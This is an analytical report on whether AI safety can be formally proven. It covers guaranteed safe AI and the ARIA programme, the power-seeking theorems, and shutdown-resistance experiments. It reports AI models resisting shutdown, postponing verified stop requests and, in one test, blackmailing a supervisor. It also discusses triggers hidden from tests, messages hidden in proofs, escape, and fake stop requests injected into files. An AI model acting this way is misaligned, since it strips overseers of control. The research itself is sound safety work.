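The check can also be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This could matter for a treaty between rivals. Carlsmith worried that a joint body could hardly approve a system without learning the secrets behind it, but with this kind of proof, inspectors would learn only whether the agent had passed.

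But the certificate would cover only the chosen number of steps. Nayebi has in mind the length of current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while a deployed agent might run for months. The check also relies on statistical queries, and sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. An agent that misbehaves only when a hundred coin flips all come up heads, or only when it receives a secret password, would pass any feasible number of trials.

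### What each theorem leaves unproved

The off-switch theorem shows how a robot will behave if its goal is to give people what they want and it treats their judgement as more reliable than its own. An official who accepts the theorem still doesn't know whether a particular network has that goal, or whether it will keep relying on people's judgement as it becomes more capable.

To apply Thornley's theorem, developers would have to show that training has removed the network's preferences about how long it runs, including in situations unlike the training questions. They would also have to show that resisting shutdown always requires the network to give something up, and that it refuses to give anything up for one outcome over another when it has no preference between them. The four language models did not refuse such trades. Even if developers showed all this, they would have no proof that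 the agent will do nothing irreparable before somebody shuts it down.

Nayebi's one-round theorem assumes an agent that maximises a particular weighted sum. Engineers can train a network on that sum, but the theorem doesn't show that the network will maximise it, or that its learned versions of honesty and caution will be accurate in untested situations. Over many rounds, realistic errors make the bound too loose to guarantee anything useful, even for a network that meets every assumption.

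## AI certified against a model of the world

The shutdown theorems depend on an agent's preferences, which nobody can read off a trained network. Guaranteed safe AI is meant to work without this knowledge. Its proponents want to calculate how a system's actions would affect its surroundings, and to let it act only if they can prove that the effects are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its name. Its co-authors include Bengio, who came close to asking for a theorem when he called for systems incapable of harming people.

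### The three components

A guaranteed safe system needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, a program that produces a certificate, meaning a proof others can check that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the formal definition, a policy is a rule that chooses the system's next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of what happens next. It may return a set of probability distributions, so that modellers don't have to invent precise figures they don't have. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier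 computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if it falls within a permitted range.

The AI can remain a black box. It sends its proposals to the verifier, and only those that pass take effect. But the world model has to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. They also want society to decide how much risk the specification allows.

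Each component can be weak or strong, and they rank the options on three scales.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
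| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Tests that would eventually cover every input if they ran for ever | A proof short enough for a person to check |

### From model to certificate

Suppose a neural network controls the outlet valve of a storage tank. The water starts at level 4, the tank overflows at level 10, and the job ends when the tank is empty. Every minute, the network reads the level and chooses a valve setting. The level then rises or falls by one, depending on how much water happens to flow in.

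The world model consists of the first three columns of this table.

| Valve setting | Chance that the level rises | Chance that it falls | Average multiplier of the danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide open | 4% | 96% | 0.496 |
| Half open | 9% | 91% | 0.991 |
| Shut | 60% | 40% | 6.04 |

The specification is that the chance of an overflow during the job must be at most one in a million.

To prove this, the verifier gives every level a danger score. The score is 1 at level 10 and shrinks to a tenth with each level below that:

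score = 10^(level − 10).

At level 4, the score is one in a million. With the valve half open, it grows tenfold if the water rises and shrinks to a tenth if the water falls, so on average the next minute multiplies it by

0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.991.

This is less than 1, so the average score falls. The verifier then runs the network on levels 1 to 9 and finds that it never shuts the valve. The average score therefore never exceeds its starting value of one in a million. An overflow would bring the score to 1, and scores are never negative, so the average score must eventually be at least the chance of an overflow. That chance is therefore at most one in a million.

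The certificate consists of the scoring rule and a list of the network's nine choices. An inspector can check it in a few minutes without understanding the network or knowing how anyone found the rule. Checking such a certificate is easier than finding it, and in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann hopes to use this on a much larger scale. AI would do the hard work of finding certificates for complex systems, and a small trusted program would check them.

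The example is easy to verify because the network can face only nine situations. A network that reads camera images can face far more than anyone could list, which makes verification much harder. The bound also covers only one job. If a million tanks each ran one job with the highest permitted chance of overflow, the chance of at least one overflow would be about 63%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators limit how often accidents of a given size may happen each year.

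### When the model is wrong

Everything so far is true of the model. Suppose that, for this network, the model's probability for any event may differ from the true probability by up to one percentage point. The true chance of an overflow is then at most

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1%. The guarantee has become ten thousand times weaker, although the proof contains no mistake.

The engineers could cause an error this large just by leaving storms out of the model. Suppose 1% of jobs take place during a storm, when the level has a 60% chance of rising each minute whatever the valve does. In those jobs, the water has about an 82% chance of reaching level 10 before the tank empties. The overall chance of an overflow is then about 0.8%, roughly eight thousand times the certified figure.

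Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, people should expect it to do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is one in ten thousand per minute, this is 99% after 100 minutes but only about 87% after a day. One remedy is to certify the system for a short period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it has been recertified.

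Another option is to include the uncertainty in the model. If the tank's engineers add storms to their model, the verifier will no longer certify one in a million, and the best figure they can justify will be about 0.8%. They can learn from this that they need a larger tank or a way to cut off the inflow, but a proof cannot make up for an unsafe tank or for missing knowledge.

The engineers also need evidence that the model is accurate. If they ran the tank about three million times without an overflow, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million, but they would then hardly need the proof. A model saves work only if they can test its parts separately and have good reason to think that the parts combine as the model assumes. In the storm example, the figures for ordinary minutes could be perfectly accurate, and the mistake was to assume that they applied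 every day.

### How a capable planner finds the errors

The 1% in the calculation was the model's error for the policy the system actually uses. Engineers are more likely to know how often the model is wrong about typical policies, which can be a very different number.

Suppose a planner chooses among many plans that look safe in the model, but 1% of them would do serious harm in reality. If it picked one at random, the risk would be 1%. But the harmful plans may also look better for the task, because they save effort by doing damage that the model leaves out. The planner would then choose a harmful plan whenever it found one. The chance of finding at least one is about 10% if it considers 10 plans and over 99% if it considers 500, so searching more plans raises the risk even though the model is no worse.

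This does not require ill will. If the tank's model leaves out where the water goes, a planner rewarded for emptying the tank quickly may flood a neighbour's cellar. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about the same effect in specifications. A simple measure of harm may track people's judgement well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises against it, so they say a specification for a strong planner may have to be highly accurate. For the same reason, the world model may also have to be highly accurate.

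This result complicates a decision to resume AI development. More capable systems search more widely, so a model that was accurate enough for one planner may not be accurate enough for a more capable one. Engineers would need to search for the model's errors at least as hard as the planner does.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that adequate world models are possible. A proof is a deduction from complete, explicit rules, and we have such rules for chess but not for biology or human behaviour. Even a modeller who knew the laws of nature perfectly would also need to know the starting conditions. To predict whether a new virus will harm someone, they might need far more detail about that person's body than anyone can measure. For a chatbot, the relevant conditions include what the reader already believes and whom they will talk to next.

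In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that someone who proves an AI is safe relative to a world model must still convince him that the model matches reality: "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, but he would rather people asked directly what might go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

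Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge them one by one. This is a good but partial answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because a problem is easier to work on when everyone can see it. It supports using world models as an aid to debate, but does not show that the resulting guarantee would be strong.

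They also argue that the model need not be exact if it is wrong only in the safe direction. The tank's engineers don't have to forecast storms if they know that the inflow pipe can carry at most 50 litres a minute and the open valve can drain 60, because the water then cannot rise in any weather while the valve is wide open. A model can also allow for a wide range of human behaviour and require the system to be safe for all of it. This works well when even the worst case is tolerable, as when a robot stops whenever a person comes near. But a cautious model of a chatbot's users would have to include people who misread its advice or use it to hurt someone, and almost no useful answer is safe to give to all of them.

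A bolder reply is that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument has two gaps. An attacker only needs to predict what will happen along the route it has chosen, while a verifier has to cover every route the system might take. The attacker's model may also be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would amount to a general AI. It would then need its own safety case.

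The most practical answer is to design systems to be verifiable, so that nobody has to verify systems that weren't built for it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, want to begin with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors. Each part would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine the parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts.

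Engineering history gives this idea some support. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures Dalrymple and colleagues cite, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge designers worked without a complete model of the world by choosing shapes and materials whose behaviour they could calculate and adding margins for what they could not.

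How hard it is to prove a machine safe depends heavily on the task chosen. One example is DNA synthesis, in which machines build genetic material to order. Tegmark and Omohundro earlier proposed that these machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds criticises this proposal, saying it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is far easier. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list needs no model of the human body, but then the proof covers only the machine. The safety of the list still depends on the biologists who wrote it.

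Finally, engineers can watch for signs that the model is wrong. With the tank's valve half open, three rises in a row should happen only about 0.07% of the time, so a monitor that detects them could switch to a backup system that closes the inflow. That is probably enough for a tank. But the method works only if the first signs of error appear before the harm is done and there is a safe state to return to, so it would be a poor defence against an AI that behaves exactly as predicted until it can no longer be stopped.

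### The record of verified software

Formal proof has a good record in software, where people write both the program and its specification. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). In 2009, its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. This rules out whole classes of error, such as crashes and buffer overflows. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly, though later work removed the assumption about the compiler.

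CompCert, developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Leroy proved that the translated program behaves as the source program prescribes, provided that the source has a well-defined meaning. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had fed random programs to many C compilers and found hundreds of bugs, including some in the most widely used compilers. The few bugs they found in CompCert were outside the part that the proof covered.

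Verified code has also withstood deliberate attack. Between 2012 and 2017, the HACMS programme, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles. According to Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, expert attackers could not break the programme's flight-control software, which included software for a manned helicopter.

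A 2017 attack on Wi-Fi shows how a correct proof can miss a serious flaw. WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks, begins with an exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved years earlier that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm whom it is talking to. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of the Belgian university KU Leuven found a way around this:

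1. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
2. The device installs the same key a second time.
3. Installing the key resets a counter that must never repeat while the key is in use.
4. Because the counter repeats, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic without ever learning the key.

The earlier proofs were still correct after the attack, because the key was still secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. But the formal model did not describe when a device installs the key, so the proofs could not cover this mistake. Users wanted their messages to stay private, and the proofs established only that the key would. Experts had studied the standard for more than a decade, and it is far simpler than a world model that includes people.

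The other obstacle has been the labor required. Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take nearly 3,000 person-years, and the real figure would be higher because the effort grows faster than the size of the system.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary AI models had to write code together with a proof that it met a given specification. They succeeded 82% of the time in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that copied files without compressing them would also meet it. Ammann herself warns that a proof is only as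 strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is still hard. As AI takes over the search for proofs, most of the remaining risk will lie in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to judge for themselves.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of the approach described in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme was originally meant to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described in a call for proposals as an AI designed to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Ammann writes that it also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers whose work people could verify.

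ARIA has since changed most of this plan.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs | A platform for certifying control systems | Fully funded and expanded to cover software, hardware and other uses |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to build the AI side of the gatekeeper | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
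| Applications | Certified AI in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Early projects allowed to finish, second phase dropped, cybersecurity now first |

Dalrymple explained the first cut in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. The second cut followed from a failed assumption. The applications were meant to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a guarded channel instead of a general chat service. This relied on the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress has disproved. Ammann, who has taken over as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has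 become less likely.

The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and so far it has produced mainly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists theory projects on how to represent uncertainty and combine formal models, several of which have closed. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical areas (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. It is now testing possible uses with companies.

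Eight new projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. Their targets range from systems with AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. More money is available on a rolling basis, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. An independent group of attackers is meant to test what the teams produce in each eight-week cycle.

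These changes do not refute guaranteed safe AI. ARIA never tested a gatekeeper on a very capable system, and when it announced the first cut it wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. But the programme's best-supported work now concerns ordinary software, where the world model is small and the specification is precise. Someone who hoped to use its results to end a halt would have evidence that AI can help make computers more secure, but very little yet about certifying AI in the wider world.

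### General systems and bounded uses

A certificate covers one system in one role. The tank's certificate would not apply if someone connected the same network to a dam. But a decision to resume AI development concerns systems that can do almost any task for anyone with access to them.

Certifying such a system for general use would require a specification of harm in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard this is even for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. The broadest specification would cover everything people might want, and anyone who could write it would already have solved a large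 part of the alignment problem.

The certificate also can't cover some of the danger, because developers have to train a system before they can verify its actions, and by then it exists on their computers. A gatekeeper checks what the system officially submits, but does nothing if someone steals the weights or the system finds another way to affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers should contain the system, so inspectors would have to approve the containment methods separately. For the committee in the earlier example, which would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, a model error of one percentage point would use up the whole allowance and leave no room for the risk of theft or escape.

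Bounded uses are much more promising. One of the paper's suggestions is an AI that interacts only with a proof checker and can only add theorems to a library. It would learn mathematics and computer science but little about people. A small program could check everything it produced, without a model of society. Some risk would remain, because a clever system might hide a message in its choice among valid proofs. Its operators could reduce this risk by asking only questions with a single correct answer, or by limiting how much it can write.

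Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, governments could grant exceptions for uses of this kind. They might let a monitored project build a stronger theorem prover while the ban on general systems stayed in force. Hatfield-Dodds points out that this arrangement would be fragile, because someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and passing the answer to a robot. So the exception would be safe only while nobody could run the system outside its gatekeeper, and preventing that is a matter of security and enforcement.

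Certificates could also help with enforcement. Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI chips that provably work only in approved places, stop after a set time or shut down on a remote command, and data centres that provably stay within limits on computing. Engineers can write these specifications today, for machines that people design from the beginning. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that rival governments could rely on such certificates with very little trust in each other. But Ammann's plan still lists as an open problem how an outsider can confirm that a proof applies to the machine in question.

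## Whether theorems about ideal agents hold of trained networks

The shutdown theorems concern agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, but training produces only weights. To apply such a theorem to a trained network, someone has to show that the network acts as though it had such preferences, and would still do so in the situations where shutdown matters.

The theorems apply to a trained network only if it has the kinds of preferences they assume. Any behavior maximises some utility function, such as one that awards a point for each action the system actually takes. A network that always shuts down and a network that never does would both maximise a function of this kind, so knowing that a network maximises some utility function doesn't by itself help predict what it will do. The theorems assume more than this. Thornley's First Theorem, for example, assumes an agent that compares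 two prospects in the same way whatever other options it has, and that doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. No one has shown that the weights of a large network encode preferences like these.

Some researchers have tried to do without evidence of which goal a network has. They count the goals it could have to see whether most of them lead to the same behavior.

### Counting reward functions

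The best-known result of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The agent in the paper moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. A reward function lists the reward for every state, and an optimal agent earns as much as that function allows.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 are assigned at random to these three outcomes, and an agent that cares about the long run chooses the one worth 3. Of the six possible assignments, two give the 3 to shutdown and four give it to one of the rooms, so the agent stays on under two-thirds of the possible goals. None of these goals includes survival itself; the agent stays on more often because doing so leads to two of the three outcomes.

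Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, *V*(*s*) is the most the agent can earn in total from that state, γ is the factor by which it discounts each later step, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2. A room where the agent can either stay or move permanently to another room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

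The general theorem compares two actions available in the same state. If the futures open after the first action include a relabelled copy of those open after the second, then for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards among states favor the first action as favor the second. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while avoiding it leaves thousands of other states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

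Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits in applying their results to real systems. The results cover only optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They noted that some reshufflings are more likely in practice than others, since designers try to choose good rewards. They also had no formal account of when power-seeking agents would take power from others, and only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

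*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the requirement that agents behave optimally. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that a change in some setting, such as its goal, can redirect its choices. Many procedures qualify, including some that learn from experience. This answers the objection that real networks are never optimal, but it doesn't establish which settings training will produce.

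### What Turner said later

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) rejects much of the use people had made of the power-seeking theorems. He writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving them, and calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He gives two reasons that bear on trained networks.

In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas when a network is trained, reward is a number that controls how strongly each example changes the weights. A network rewarded for an action becomes more likely to repeat it, but the mathematics of the update does not imply that the network will pursue reward, or anything else, as a goal. That leaves open what networks learn to pursue, and Turner himself mentions that human brains learn partly from reward and that people often come to care about something close to it.

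His other reason is that counting gives false predictions elsewhere. He quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's argument about memorisation. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, so by counting, almost every network should fail. Suppose a task has 100 yes-or-no questions and training covers 80. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer the other 20, and only 211 of them get at least 18 right. If training picked among these at random, a network would do that well about 0.02% of the time. Real networks often generalise well, as Belrose and Pope illustrate with one that learned to add four-digit numbers. Counting ignores how strongly training favours some functions over others.

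In his essay, Turner mainly disputes the claim that ordinary language-model training will produce systems that secretly plot against their makers. He excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. When a reader asked about long training on tasks with measurable outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because a developer who trains for agency may well get it. That exception matters more now that companies sell models as agents for long software tasks. Turner still supports rules that would take effect if someone observed a system seeking power. He rightly objects to predicting such behavior from a counting argument.

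### The swapped rewards

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training mathematically by considering every reward function for which the network's behavior in training was optimal. Several goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a network was trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the network ran past it to the end.

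Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. It has not encountered any of the states it could reach from there. It can return to some of them repeatedly, earning the reward each time.

Suppose the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9 and can stay in a certain room forever. As in the earlier example with this discount, its visits to the room count as 10 in present terms, while it visits the shutdown state only once. If its goal gives 5 to shutdown and 0.3 to the room, shutting down is worth 5 and carrying on is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.3 and carrying on is worth 10 × 5 = 50, so the agent carries on. Training never included either state, so both goals fit the training equally well.

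The swap always works, because a goal can favor shutdown here only if shutdown's single reward is greater than the room's. With *n* such rooms, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* different swapped versions that favor carrying on. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine rooms and 99% for 99 rooms.

To turn that share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the network is equally likely to learn each of these goals. They list this assumption along with several others: that the network learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that the new situation does not lead to any state encountered in training.

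Some less conspicuous assumptions matter a good deal, such as the proof's assumption that rewards are never negative. Rewards could be negative if running were a burden to the agent. Suppose shutdown is worth −3 and each of ten visits to the room is worth −1. The agent compares −3 with −10 and shuts down. After the two values are swapped, it compares −1 with −30 and still shuts down. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover this agent.

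### Snakes, old ladies and Dreamland

Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal probability. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The person has never seen an albino snake but has learned about theft and cruelty, so the number of bad options barely affects the chance that they walk away. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an artificial agent would have at most an even chance of walking away, and each added bad option would lower that chance. But networks learn features that many situations share, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

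*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar point about Turner's reshufflings. Someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her could also have blackmailed or murdered her. These extra options increase the number of reshuffled versions of that person's values in which crime ranks highest, but they don't show that the person was lucky to turn out decent.

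Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller defines the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. At the fork with two rooms, a Dreamland of ten states would hold ten of the twelve places where the agent could settle, so about 83% of reward assignments would lead it to enter Dreamland. If the theorem is a good guide to real agents, anyone can make them harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do. It is hard to see a third possibility, and the fractions in these theorems should not be read as probabilities.

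Networks do generalise from similar cases, as Thorstad's alternative holds, but this can lead them to ignore shutdown requests as well as obey them. The CoinRun network was generalising from similar cases when it ran past the coin. A model's response to a shutdown request depends on which cases the request resembles. A model trained on long tasks may have earned reward thousands of times for getting past error messages, missing files and interrupted processes. If a request to stop resembles these obstacles, generalising well from training will make the model ignore it. Thorstad accepts that today's training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could help.

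He also reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the right answer to an outrageous question, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model does on its own in the middle of a task.

### What survives a weaker assumption

The swapping argument does not need all goals to be equally likely. Suppose instead that each swapped goal is at least *c* times as likely as the goal it came from. The *n* swapped versions together are then at least *cn* times as likely as the original, so the chance that the network avoids shutdown is at least

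*cn*/(1 + *cn*).

| Likelihood of each swapped goal relative to the original (*c*) | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 9 rooms | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 999 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 90% | at least 99.9% |
| 0.1 | at least 47% | at least 99% |
| 0.01 | at least 8% | at least 91% |
| 0.001 | at least 0.9% | at least 50% |

With many rooms, the conclusion seems to survive even if training strongly favors shutdown, but the right-hand column assumes that the 999 rooms are separate prizes. If the network has learned to distinguish only between obeying a request and disobeying it, the rooms all share one value and *n* is 1. The bound is then 50% at most, and about 1% if *c* is 0.01. So the result depends almost entirely on *c* and on what the network has learned to distinguish, and nobody can calculate either for a large model. Turner likewise says that anyone who wants to rescue a counting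 argument would have to work out what share of the possible weights leads to the behavior, which is much harder than counting functions.

If training never involves shutdown or anything like it, a goal that accepts shutdown and a goal that resists it can both fit the training perfectly. Good performance in such training therefore cannot prove that a network will accept shutdown. One goal that fits the training but resists shutdown is enough to establish this, so the argument needs no probabilities. This is the most useful part of the theorem for a decision to resume, because it rules out one kind of assurance and shows that developers' training data must include shutdown or something like it. Thornley's training for same-length preferences is one attempt to supply such data.

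*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar middle position. It finds some truth in the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, but finds that the idea is little help in predicting what an agent will do, because in many situations none of the agent's options clearly offers more power than the others. Predictions improve if the agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is also the case that worries people most.

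Thorstad adds that an agent might find power useful and still not pursue it. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity and would accept the consequences. That depends on what the agents' goals are, and the counting theorems were meant to avoid claims about those goals.

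### Models told to stop

Researchers can observe a model's behavior directly in experiments. In one test described by Thorstad, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The most thorough study he discusses is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models mathematics problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

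When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed this up in 2025 with three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when the researchers strengthened the request and explained that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted more on hearing this. The most likely explanation for most of the original resistance is that the models had two conflicting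 instructions and guessed which one mattered.

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, reported a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a shutdown request and see what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether it came from the trusted operator. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in all. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from real conversations with developers.

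Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the models had no way to check a request. In another test, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read while working. The right response in that case is to carry on with the task.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
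|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the Terminal-Bench tests, models that had no way to verify stop requests tended to obey fake ones if they obeyed real ones. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests. Fable 5 stopped for only one, but it also failed to stop for 23% of the real requests. That failure rate fell almost to zero once it could tell real requests from fake ones. An agent that stops for anyone who can insert a sentence into a file is also unsafe, so a definition of corrigibility has to specify whose commands count.

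In the developer conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Kimi verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". In another case, when told that it had nearly exhausted its budget and must stop, it hurried to apply a fix first.

### What such tests reveal about a theorem's assumptions

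The theorems predict resistance from agents that prefer to continue because continuing serves their goals. Some of the models gave explanations that sound like this. Biyani and colleagues had another model label the stated reasons, and in 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the set of recordings, the reason was that the task comes first. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-bench, about half of the failures came with no explanation. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its behavior.

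The models don't behave much like an agent with one settled preference. Under Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers to continue and meets the other conditions reliably prevents shutdown. Qwen usually complied, and its failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% near the end. In the developer conversations, it failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. One sentence in Grok 4's prompt changed it from nearly always resisting to almost never resisting.

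These models might still satisfy the theorem's conditions. An agent with perfectly stable preferences could respond to the wording of a request, because the wording is evidence of who sent it and how urgent it is. A model could also have different goals under different prompts, in which case the theorem might hold for each combination of network and prompt. Anyone relying on the theorem would then need to know about every prompt the system might receive. The signature check is also ambiguous. Fable 5 behaved differently when it could check the signature, which seems to violate the condition that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. But the set-up also specified which operator to trust, so the model had new information as well as a new option.

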